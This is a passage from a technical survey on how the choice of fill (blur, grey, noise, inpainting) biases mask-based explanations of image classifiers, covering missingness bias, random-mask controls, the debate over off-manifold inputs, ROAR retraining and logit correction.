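ResNet-50 and ViT-S were trained on complete, labeled photographs. Many newer models are trained partly on incomplete images, so masked inputs may be closer to their training distribution.

A masked autoencoder is a vision transformer first trained to reconstruct an image from a random subset of its patches, often only 25%. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) fine-tuned such a model for classification and tested it on ten ImageNet classes. The model's accuracy stayed high with the half of the patches it attended to most hidden, and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden. ResNet-50's answers were largely unrelated to the picture with 25% hidden, though the two studies use different images and measures.

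This kind of training drops the hidden patches, so it makes the model familiar with missing patches but not necessarily with black, grey or blurred ones. Shrivastava and colleagues also blurred whole images, and accuracy fell only from 89.8% at the lightest setting to 80.8% at the strongest. But their largest kernel was 11 by 11 pixels, so the effective radius never exceeded about 3 pixels, far below the 10 to 20 that mask optimizers use.

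They also compared the model's embeddings of clean and degraded images. At the strongest blur, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.92 for images that the model still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong. A large drop in similarity is therefore another possible warning sign for a single composite. It has the same weakness as the detector score, because hiding real evidence also changes the embedding.

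Training on masked images does not always help. *PoseBench* (2026) tests how well models retrieve images by an object's pose when something real blocks the view. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, lost the least performance as the object became less visible. BEiT, which learns by predicting hidden patches, was among the models that lost the most. DeiT III lost almost nothing, but only because its results were already poor with the object in full view. A small drop under masking is therefore a sign of robustness only if the model does well on the clean images. Real obstructions also have natural texture and lighting, so this test measures the effect of missing content rather than the effect of a fill.

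*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares standard CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, with a version trained on masked images and with DREAM, which also learns to reconstruct images. Both alternatives beat standard CLIP by roughly 0.7% once masking covers more than 20% of the picture. Above 80%, DREAM is more than six times as accurate as standard CLIP. Architecture also matters. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP did about equally well on unobstructed images, but the transformers did much better when scattered obstructions covered the vehicle.

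Some training recipes for convolutional networks replace random image regions with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy with grey patches than a standard one. But it still used the outline of the hidden region as a clue for some classes, such as sunglasses and megaliths. Knowing whether a model was trained with erased regions, and in which colour they were filled, helps when choosing a fill.

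### From hard patches to smooth masks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from random masks or masks based on a ranking. Most of these masks have hard edges, and most of the explanations tested come from LIME. Applying the results to smooth, optimized masks is therefore an extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect either less bias or more.

A smooth mask usually creates fewer edges. Forty-nine scattered patches of 16 by 16 pixels cover the same area as one square of 112 by 112, but their borders can total 3,136 pixels, compared with 448 for the square. The table, from Balasubramanian and Feizi's results, shows how much this affects ResNet-50's accuracy with a black fill, averaged over all amounts of masking.

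| Hidden regions | Random order | Most salient first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 patches | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Hiding square patches at random did more damage than hiding the most important ones first, presumably because scattered squares resemble a maze, while the salient patches tend to form one block. With superpixels, which follow the contours of the image, hiding the important regions first did more damage than random hiding, as it should.

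Blur should also soften the effect. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) tested whether hiding the regions chosen by real saliency methods changes predictions more than hiding random pixels, using three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. Deleting pixels separated the two poorly on all four models, as did filling with the mean colour on the three convolutional networks. They report this problem for blur only on AlexNet, the oldest of the four. But in some of their examples, blurring random pixels changes the prediction while most of the picture remains visible.

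If one in 1,000 masks of a given size misleads the classifier, a test with 100 random masks has a 90% chance of missing all of them, but an optimizer that follows the gradient may still find one.

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues tested one optimized mask method, Fong and Vedaldi's, on ResNet-50 with a 14 by 14 mask, a black fill and a little added noise. Hiding the patches that the mask ranked highest changed predictions no faster than hiding random patches. They attribute this to missingness bias. But the same test, which hides hard black patches on ResNet-50, had also failed to distinguish LIME's rankings from random ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether the mask itself was wrong, and it has no bearing on blur.

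### A control with random masks

The most useful check for a particular mask is to hide random regions of the same area and smoothness, using the same fill, and compare the results with the mask's. For a deletion mask, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the mask's fill and perturbation operator, and the class score of its composite.
2. Generate an image of random noise and blur it until its blobs are about as large as the regions in the mask.
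3. Rank the pixels of the blurred noise and the values of the mask from lowest to highest. Give each noise pixel the mask value with the same rank. The new mask then has exactly the same area and the same number of half-hidden pixels as the original, in random places.
4. Add up the differences between neighbouring values in both masks. If the totals differ much, change the blur of the noise and repeat the ranking.
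5. Discard masks that cover much of the object, and keep about 100 of the rest.
6. Build the composites with the original fill and operator, and record each score and predicted label.

A quicker version is to mirror or rotate the original mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a similar control to isolate the effect of a mask's outline. They cut each object-shaped mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which keeps the area and colour but destroys the outline.

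The table shows invented results for three deletion masks of the robin photograph, each optimized with a different fill and hiding 15% of the picture. The untouched photograph has a robin probability of 0.92.

| Fill | Robin probability, optimized mask | Median robin probability, 100 random masks | Random masks that change the label | Most common new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 20 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 4 | finch |
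| Dataset mean | 0.08 | 0.74 | 17 | carton |
| Black | 0.05 | 0.31 | 63 | crossword puzzle |

With blur, hiding random background barely changes the score, so the optimized mask's effect depends on where it lies or on its exact pattern. With black, a typical random mask produces about 70% of the optimized mask's drop without touching the bird, so we learn little about the robin from the optimized black mask. The counts are rough, since 4 label changes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%. Labels also change more easily when the top two classes had similar scores in the original prediction, so the scores matter as well as the label changes.

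For a preservation mask, the random masks keep a region of the same size and hide everything else. Low scores are normal here, and the predicted labels are more informative than the scores. If most of the random masks lead to the same confident label, such as "jigsaw puzzle", the fill is probably providing evidence for that class. If most of them still lead to "robin", the fill has left the bird recognizable.

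Random masks cannot rule out a pattern that only an optimizer would find. One way to test for such a pattern is to run the same optimizer again with the same mask size, but allow it to hide only background. If the new mask lowers the score almost as far as the original did, either the background contains real evidence or the optimizer can mislead the classifier without hiding any of the bird. Moving the background mask by a few pixels helps to distinguish these cases, because a mask over a real object should keep most of its effect, unlike a finely tuned pattern.

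## What a mask is evidence of when its inputs are unnatural

Flip rates and random masks can show that a classifier is responding to the fill. Researchers disagree about what an optimized mask is evidence of in that case. Some say it cannot explain real predictions, while others see it as a legitimate experiment on the network. Two very small models illustrate the disagreement.

### Two models that agree on all real data

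Suppose a dataset has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, as neighbouring pixels in a smooth sky nearly are. Both are 0 in half of the examples and 1 in the other half. Model A returns x₁, and model B returns x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). The difference x₁ − x₂ is zero for every real input, so the two models give the same output on all real data.

For the input (1, 1), both models return 1. Replacing x₂ with 0 doesn't change model A's output, because A never reads x₂, but it raises model B's output to 11. The input (1, 0) never occurs in the data, and on real data both models return only 0 or 1. The dispute is about whether the jump to 11 belongs in an explanation of why B returned 1.

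### The objection from extrapolation

One side argues that it doesn't belong there, because the model did not learn that jump from the data. Both models are weighted sums, with weights (1, 0) for A and (11, −10) for B. When the features are equal, only the sum of the weights affects the output, and that sum is 1 in both models. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value, which is 1 in A and 21 in B. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights during training, would pull this difference towards zero. The change in output when x₂ is replaced with 0 therefore reflects the starting values and the training settings.

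Hase and colleagues' objection about random starting values applies this argument to neural networks in general. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", because people expect them to show what the model has learned. In their example, a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and someone then removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which the model cannot have learned from that data.

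Hase and colleagues also compared ordinary text classifiers with classifiers whose training included partly hidden texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, they searched for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing the words found by their best search method lowered confidence by an average of 73 percentage points in the ordinary models and 48 in the others. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. But the second group was also trained to answer from fragments, which would reduce the drop even if unfamiliarity had no effect, so the 25-point gap does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

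Chang and colleagues take the same side, and Sarpong and Commey list off-manifold inputs among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

### The case for changing the inputs anyway

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the opposite view. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. A robin's breast and wing occur together in nature, but anyone can change the numbers for one without changing those for the other. Since the numbers cause the output, setting some of them and observing the result is an ordinary causal experiment. An engineer can likewise test a circuit at voltages that never occur in normal use.

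On this view, the jump to 11 is a true and useful finding. It shows that B uses x₂ and A does not, and it predicts how the two would differ if a faulty sensor produced (1, 0).

This argument does not favour grey or blur. Janzing and colleagues recommend a marginal fill, which averages over the values that the hidden features take across the whole dataset, regardless of what is visible. For a photograph, this means pasting in the same region from many randomly chosen photographs and averaging the scores. The pasted pixels keep their usual relation to one another but are unrelated to the visible ones.

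In their experiments they use linear models and take a feature's correct importance to be its weight times its distance from the average. Marginal fills came closer to this standard than fills that depend on the visible features. But the standard is correct only if an explanation should describe the model's weights, which is the point in dispute.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice of fill depends on the purpose. They use Shapley values, which measure a feature's importance as its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. With marginal fills, Shapley values are "true to the model", because a feature that the model ignores gets no credit. With fills that take the visible features into account, they are "true to the data", because correlated features share the credit.

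Their first case is a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. They set each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model. That was almost bound to happen, because for a logistic regression this ranking is based on replacing features with their averages, which is also what the test does.

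In the second case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model did not use. This is a fairer test because the correct answer did not depend on the model, but it measures how well a ranking finds causes in nature rather than how well it explains a prediction.

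In most cases, Chen and colleagues prefer explanations that are true to the model, since the aim is usually to explain the model itself. Both approaches would give the same result if the features were independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so in photographs the results can differ widely. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them "a source of controversy" and computes both versions.

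Fong and Vedaldi's position lies between these two. They accept that an artifact shows something real about the network. If a swirl on a cup's rim makes the label disappear, the network does have that weakness, which would matter to someone studying its security. But they wanted to describe the network's normal behaviour. Fong and colleagues likewise call such changes "pathological".

### Removal as an average over plausible content

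Those who want explanations to stay close to the data have a precise ideal of removal. Let x_V be the visible pixels and r a possible content for the hidden ones. The score after removal is

$$v(x_V)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r\mid x_V)}\bigl[f_c(x_V,r)\bigr]$$

This is a conditional expectation. Computing it would mean running the classifier on every photograph that matches the visible part and averaging the scores, weighted by how often each photograph occurs. If the mask hides a robin on a lawn, the matching photographs might have a robin, a blackbird, a ball or only grass in the hidden region.

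The ideal comes from probability theory. If the classifier's output is the true probability of class c given the whole picture, then

$$\sum_{r}p(c\mid x_V,r)\,p(r\mid x_V)=p(c\mid x_V)$$

so the average is the probability of the class given the visible part alone. The score of a picture with a grey rectangle has no such meaning in general. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. They also prove that several other kinds of removal approximate it under certain conditions. For instance, filling with the average is exact if the features are independent and the model is linear. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) applies the same ideal to Shapley values.

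No collection contains many photographs with exactly the same lawn, so methods such as FIDO sample the hidden part of the photograph from a generative model.

### The example under every fill

The table shows what models A and B return for the input (1, 1) when a fill replaces one or both features. The entries for noise, marginal and conditional fills are averages over many draws.

| Fill | A, x₂ hidden | B, x₂ hidden | A, x₁ hidden | B, x₁ hidden | Either model, both hidden |
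|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Constant 0.5, the dataset mean | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise with mean 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, values from other examples | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur, the average of the two features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first four fills show that A ignores x₂ and that B compares the two features, but they also make B give outputs that it never produces on real data. The three rows with the same numbers come from fills that affect B differently. When x₂ is hidden from B, a constant of 0.5 always gives 6, whereas a marginal fill gives 1 half the time and 11 otherwise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes B's output vary with a standard deviation of 2.

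The conditional fill keeps every input realistic, so it cannot distinguish A from B. Removing x₁ alone also has no effect under this fill, even though x₁ is the only feature A uses, because the fill can always recover x₁ from x₂. Janzing and colleagues use model A as their counterexample to conditional removal. Revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it second adds nothing, so x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.25 even though A never uses it.

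Blur matches the conditional fill when it hides one feature, but it does so by copying the information it is supposed to remove. The output therefore stays at 1 even when both features are hidden.

An optimizer can therefore return different masks for the same model, depending on the fill. Under the preservation objective with a fill of 0, the mask for A keeps x₁. With a conditional fill, keeping only x₂ works as well as keeping only x₁. The mask that keeps x₂ correctly shows that x₂ is enough to predict A's output on real data, but it is wrong as a map of the inputs A uses.

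A generative model only approximates the conditional fill. If it fills x₂ with 0.9 instead of 1, A still returns 1 but B returns 2. A network that is very sensitive to unnatural combinations can therefore respond to flaws in the fill that a person would hardly notice.

### A porcupine that scores higher with most of the picture blurred

Model B also shows how part of an input can score higher than the whole. With x₂ replaced by 0, it returns 11 instead of 1. Similarly, in an example from Fong and colleagues, VGG16 gave a porcupine photograph a higher score when all but about 15% of the image was blurred than when it was untouched.

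Their paper does not explain the result. It reports that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rises steadily as the optimizer is allowed to keep more of the picture, but this test covers only areas smaller than the one at which the score first matches the original's. In the porcupine photograph, the score must fall again somewhere between 15% and 100% of the picture, a range the test leaves out.

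Hiding the background may raise the score because the background contains evidence against a porcupine. Since the score is a logit, that evidence must lower the porcupine logit itself rather than just support another class. If it does, replacing the background with other natural scenery should also raise the score, and hiding small pieces of the background should show which ones lowered it.

Alternatively, the blur may add evidence for the animal's class. Wildlife photographs often show a sharp animal against a soft background, and VGG16 may have learned this from its training pictures. If so, blurring the background outside a hand-drawn outline of the animal, with no optimization, should also raise the score, but making the background grey should not. The soft background would be a real regularity in the data, but the mask would attribute its effect to the porcupine's pixels.

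The search itself could also produce the excess. The optimizer takes 1,600 steps to raise the composite's score, while the original photograph is not adjusted at all. Even small, meaningless fluctuations in score between composites would let the best one score higher than the photograph. An excess produced this way should shrink when the mask moves by a few pixels and mostly disappear in a second network trained from different starting values.

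Finally, the network may be extrapolating, as model B does. If so, training a new network on partly blurred images should remove the excess. Hase and colleagues' results on text suggest what such a test could show. They subtracted the model's confidence on the kept words from its confidence on the full text, so a negative number means the model was more confident when it saw only the kept words. The table shows averages for their best search, in percentage points.

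| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training that included partly hidden texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 |

The excess disappeared on SNLI, as expected if extrapolation caused it, but remained on the other four datasets. On Evidence Inference, the fragments chosen by LIME also scored about 15 points higher than the full text after the new training. LIME does not search directly for the highest-scoring fragment, so selection probably doesn't fully explain this result. The rest of the document may have distracted the model. Similarly, a masked image scoring higher than the original does not prove that the score is an artifact.

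### Training on only the pixels that a mask keeps

A mask that looks like nonsense may still mark real evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested this by training new networks on images with almost all their pixels blanked out.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 out of 1,024. They replaced the hidden pixels with the dataset mean. The original networks were slightly more confident on these scattered pixels than on the full pictures, much as VGG16 was with the porcupine. Four people who tried to name the class from such pixels were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

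Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only these pixels and tested them on new photographs reduced in the same way. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Training and test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full photographs | 95.2% |
| The 5% of pixels selected with a trained network | 95.0% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Pixels selected with ResNet18 worked equally well for training the other two architectures. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full photographs. The selected pixels often lay outside the object, for example in the bamboo around a panda or the plate and table around a pizza. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels carry real statistical signals, which a network can learn and apply to new photographs. If they are right, an explanation can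 be faithful to the model even when it looks meaningless to a person.

The result weakens the assumption that an odd-looking mask must be an artifact, but it doesn't show that the original network used those pixels on full photographs. Carter and colleagues note that a network trained on fragments may rely on different features, and their fragment-trained ResNet18 networks labelled only 21% of full photographs correctly. The selected pixels also depended on the network. Without retraining, a second ResNet18 with different starting values labelled only 26% of the first one's fragments correctly, while the first labelled 95% correctly. This fits Hase and colleagues' concern about random starting values, although Carter and colleagues think it happens because the data contains many different signals and each network learns some of them.

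The positions of the masked pixels could also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this leak in tests that retrain a network on masked images. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the mask always covers the object, a new network can learn the answer from the mask's position.

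To separate the two sources of information, let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked picture. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Rong and colleagues show that

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the picture. If the picture shows exactly where the mask is, this term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts towards the new network's accuracy.

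Carter and colleagues' test seems open to this leak. They replaced every hidden pixel with the same value, so a new network can recover nearly all their positions. They also selected pixels using the original network's predicted class, in both the training and test photographs, so the positions may encode that class. The comparison with random pixels cannot rule this out, because random positions carry no information about the class. Training a network on the positions alone, with white for kept pixels and black for hidden ones, would measure the leak directly.

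### The question each fill can answer

None of these fills measures importance in general. Each compares the original photograph with a different alternative.

| Fill | Question that the mask can answer |
|---|---|
| Constant colour | Where does replacing the picture with this flat colour change the score most? |
| Noise | Where does replacing the picture with this kind of static change the score most, for one sample or on average? |
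| Blur | Where does the score depend on detail finer than this blur radius, given that coarse colour and layout remain? |
| Marginal, regions from other photographs | Where does the score change most when the content no longer fits its surroundings? |
| Conditional, approximated by a generative fill | Which regions tell the classifier something that the rest of the picture doesn't already reveal? |

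Sarpong and Commey accept that an explanation changes with the fill, because changing the fill changes the question. They see a failure only when researchers don't state the fill or when they present one result as the definitive explanation. "The pixels the classifier uses" is therefore too broad a caption for a blur mask. A better caption is "the smallest region whose blurring at σ = 20 removes 90% of the robin score," because it describes what the optimizer searched for and a reader can check it.

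## Making masked inputs more familiar to the model

If the checks show that a classifier is responding to the fill, researchers can reduce the mismatch either by changing the fill so that composites look more like photographs or by changing how the classifier handles hidden regions. Most of the evidence for both methods comes from LIME or random patches rather than optimized masks.

### Painting in the hidden region

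An inpainter is a network that takes an image and a binary map of its missing pixels and fills them in with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter called DeepFill to three attribution methods: sliding a grey patch across the image, LIME, and Fong and Vedaldi's mask optimizer. They explained the predictions of two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for scenes.

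To compare how much each fill removes, they covered the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and ran another classifier, InceptionV3, on the results. It still identified the species correctly in 26.4% of the blurred pictures, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those with noise. Noise may have scored lowest partly because it misled the classifier, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill is good. The 8.9% for inpainting is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so either the surroundings identify some of the birds or DeepFill painted some of them back in.

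Inpainted images disturbed the classifier less than grey-filled ones. Replacing a patch of 53 by 53 pixels outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average with grey and by 0.04 with inpainting. With LIME's grey samples, about a fifth of predictions went to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. With inpainted samples, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

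Adding the inpainter to the original soft-mask optimizer did not make its masks more accurate in preliminary runs, so Agarwal and Nguyen switched to an on/off mask in a version called MP2. It starts with the whole image visible and divides the mask into a 28 by 28 grid. At each step it hides the two remaining cells with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to 0.001. MP2 has no size or smoothness penalty. MP2-G runs the same search but uses the inpainter to fill the hidden cells.

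The table gives their results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion score is the average class probability as grey replaces the pixels in order of importance. Lower is better in both columns.

| Search and fill | Localization error | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, blur | 29.35% | 0.165 |
| MP2, blur | 24.40% | 0.153 |
| MP2-G, inpainter | 24.03% | 0.131 |
| FIDO, same inpainter | 27.90% | 0.164 |

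Nearly all of the improvement in localization came from the new search. The inpainter added 0.37 points, or about 7 photographs out of 2,000. It contributed more to the deletion score, which is better evidence because that test uses grey rather than the inpainter's own output.

Agarwal and Nguyen attribute FIDO's weaker results to its preservation objective. DeepFill was trained to fill gaps in scenes, but preservation requires it to generate a whole scene around an object. In their examples, it put feathers and beaks into the background. This explanation is plausible, but FIDO also searches differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of the objective.

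### Why an inpainter needs an on/off mask

An inpainter has to treat a partly masked pixel as either visible context or part of the gap. The usual workaround is to threshold the mask, and the results of the FIDO experiments depended strongly on the threshold.

Part of the trouble comes from how the image and the fill are blended. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the inpainter copies visible pixels unchanged. The fill then equals the original wherever the mask value is above 0.5, so x(u) − r(u) is zero and so is the slope. A deletion run that starts with everything visible therefore never gets a direction from the classifier for changing the mask. Some inpainters reproduce visible pixels with small errors, and if the code doesn't restore the originals, those errors determine the slope.

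The composite changes abruptly at the threshold. If a robin pixel has brightness 184 and the inpainter would replace it with grass of brightness 90, the composite shows 184 at a mask value of 0.51 but about 136 at 0.49. Below the threshold, the picture shows a faint robin over inpainted grass, which is hardly more natural than a blurred patch.

On/off masks avoid both problems, whether the optimizer samples them from probabilities, as FIDO does, or grows them cell by cell, as MP2 does. The inpainter must still recompute the fill whenever the hidden region changes, because the context it works from also changes.

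### The time for each step

Agarwal and Nguyen report that DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. Lindl and colleagues use a newer inpainter, LaMa, inside LIME. This raised the time for one explanation from 4.4 to 12.1 seconds, an increase of about 8 milliseconds for each of LIME's usual 1,000 samples.

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise over many steps, take longer. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 figure of five days on one processor for Stable Diffusion to generate 50,000 pictures, or about 8.6 seconds each. They expect faster models to cut the time by orders of magnitude.

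The table converts these figures into the time that filling alone would add to a mask optimization. The processors differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Inpainter | 300 steps, one fill each | 2,000 steps, four fills each |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| DeepFill | 1 minute | 27 minutes |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 speed | 43 minutes | 19 hours |

LaMa is therefore fast enough to use when explaining single photographs. Diffusion at the older speed is practical for checking a finished mask but not for finding one.

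### Widening the mask

LaMa can rebuild objects such as the rose hips from traces at the edge of the mask, so Lindl and colleagues widen the hidden region by a fixed number of pixels before inpainting. LaMa then painted background where the rose hips had been. In other examples, without widening, the object reappeared and the classifier's confidence stayed high, but widening by 8 pixels made the confidence fall sharply.

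The best amount of widening is uncertain. Lindl and colleagues scored explanations of 100 photographs with the Saliency Metric, where lower is better. The mean was −1.63 for ordinary LIME, −1.77 for LaMa without widening, −1.82 with 3 pixels of widening and −1.69 with 8. The middle half of the scores for each setting spans more than 1, so differences of 0.05 between widths mean little.

Widening also changes the region that an optimized mask identifies as affecting the score. A round region that covers 15% of a 224-pixel image covers about 17% after widening by 3 pixels and 20% after widening by 8. A thin or scattered mask grows much more because it has more border for its area. Since the score change comes from masking the whole widened region, both the size penalty and the published mask should include all of it.

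Realistic fills made LIME's explanations more stable in one study and less stable in another. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps varied less between random samples with inpainting than with grey. Lindl and colleagues found the reverse when they compared inpainting with LIME's default, which fills each region with its average colour. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the default scored 0.89, and the inpainters LaMa and DeepFill scored 0.85 and 0.72. One reason may be that an inpainter's output for a region depends on which other regions are hidden, whereas the region's average colour is always the same.

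The evidence for masks comes from the supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models* (2020), which compares masks made on grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side. Using the inpainter raised the rank correlation between these masks from 0.52 to 0.70, but a measure of structural similarity stayed at 0.48.

### Evidence restored and bias added

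A good inpainter can also restore evidence from context, as when a GAN paints in a car beside a traffic light. In an example from Balasubramanian and Feizi, an inpainter paints a hidden snout back onto a dog. Leaving the snout out of the mask is then right under the conditional ideal, but wrong for someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses snouts.

A weaker inpainter restores less of the masked content but adds errors. The fills also depend on the inpainter's training data. LaMa was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so its fills can differ from what ImageNet photographs would contain.

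Aghakishiyeva and colleagues show both the appeal and the limits of photorealistic fills. They took drone photographs of harbour seals, outlined the seals that a detector had found, and used Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 photographs. They conclude that the detector relies on the seals' shape rather than on the background. Covering the seals with grey patches could not have shown this as clearly.

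They also tried to replace the seals with boats. Stable Diffusion produced convincing boats in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled 10 of those boats as seals. Of two boats that looked alike, one could go undetected while the other was detected with a confidence of 0.45. The researchers fixed the random seed, so each result comes from a single completion. The conditional ideal is an average over many completions, and a single completion can be far from that average even if it looks realistic.

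People judged the realism of these edits by eye, so inpainted composites still need the same random-mask control as grey ones.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

The alternative is to keep the hidden content out of the calculation. In a vision transformer, one way is to drop the tokens of hidden patches, which reduced missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Another is to mask attention, the step in which each patch collects information from the others in proportions set by a softmax. The mask sets the softmax weights of hidden patches to zero.

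Attention could in principle accept fractional mask values. Adding the logarithm of a patch's mask value m to its attention score multiplies its weight by m before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A mask optimizer would then have a gradient to use and would need no fill. But the model wasn't trained on partially weighted patches either, so the mismatch with training would occur inside the network instead of in the image.

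### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Convolutional networks need a complete grid, so Balasubramanian and Feizi pass an on/off mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, they fill a band just inside the hidden region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards until the band is as wide as the filter. This prevents the sharp edge that zeros would create. The convolution then runs as usual, and an output cell counts as visible if its filter covered any visible cell. Before the final layer, the network averages its features over the visible cells only.

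The method uses the original weights and needs no training. If nothing is masked, every step reduces to the ordinary calculation, so the network's outputs on complete photographs stay the same.

With half of the 16 by 16 patches removed at random, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy. Averaged over all masking levels, its accuracy was 58% with layer masking and 24% with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi also made LIME explanations with each method, then greyed out the 20 patches ranked highest in each explanation. Accuracy fell to 33% for explanations made with layer masking, compared with 61% for grey and 70% for black, even though using grey in the test should have favored the explanations made with grey.

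Balasubramanian and Feizi define layer masking for on/off masks, so a soft-mask optimizer would need a new version or a search like FIDO's. Small holes also disappear from the mask after the first layer. ResNet-50's first filter is 7 pixels wide, so every filter position over a narrower hole touches a visible pixel, which leaves no hidden cells in the mask. The network then processes the averages from the hole's border as if they were image content, so a speckled mask would act much like a local blur.

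### Retraining on masked images

Training a model on masked images makes the fill familiar to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) use this idea in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the top-ranked share with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified training images. A better ranking should make the new network lose more accuracy.

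Their control with random pixels shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of the pictures correctly. Networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary networks on complete photographs. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the ordinary network could not use it.

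Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can mislead a test. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they replaced features in that order, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been replaced.

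ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 modified datasets. Testing a mask optimizer this way would also require optimizing a mask for every training image. At 300 steps per image, ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would need 384 million steps before any retraining begins.

The only ROAR results covered here for optimized masks come from the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. A smooth mask's good ROAR score may therefore partly reflect its smoothness. The position of the mask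 can also reveal the class to the retrained network.

One round of training on random masks is enough to make a model handle a fill, provided the masks resemble the optimizer's in shape, softness and fill. This does not require ROAR's rankings.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct its logits. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of logits for a masked picture and computes

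$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

For K classes, W is a K by K matrix and b is a list of K offsets. Suppose a robin photograph with black patches gets a logit of 3 for robin and 4 for carton. An offset of −2 for carton raises the probability of robin from 0.27 to 0.73. The matrix allows more general corrections, such as lowering the carton logit only when the crossword puzzle logit is also high.

To fit W and b, they run the classifier on pairs of complete and masked pictures. The target for each masked picture is the class c that the classifier predicted for the complete one. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

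$$\ell(W,b)=\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{(Wz+b)_k}-(Wz+b)_c$$

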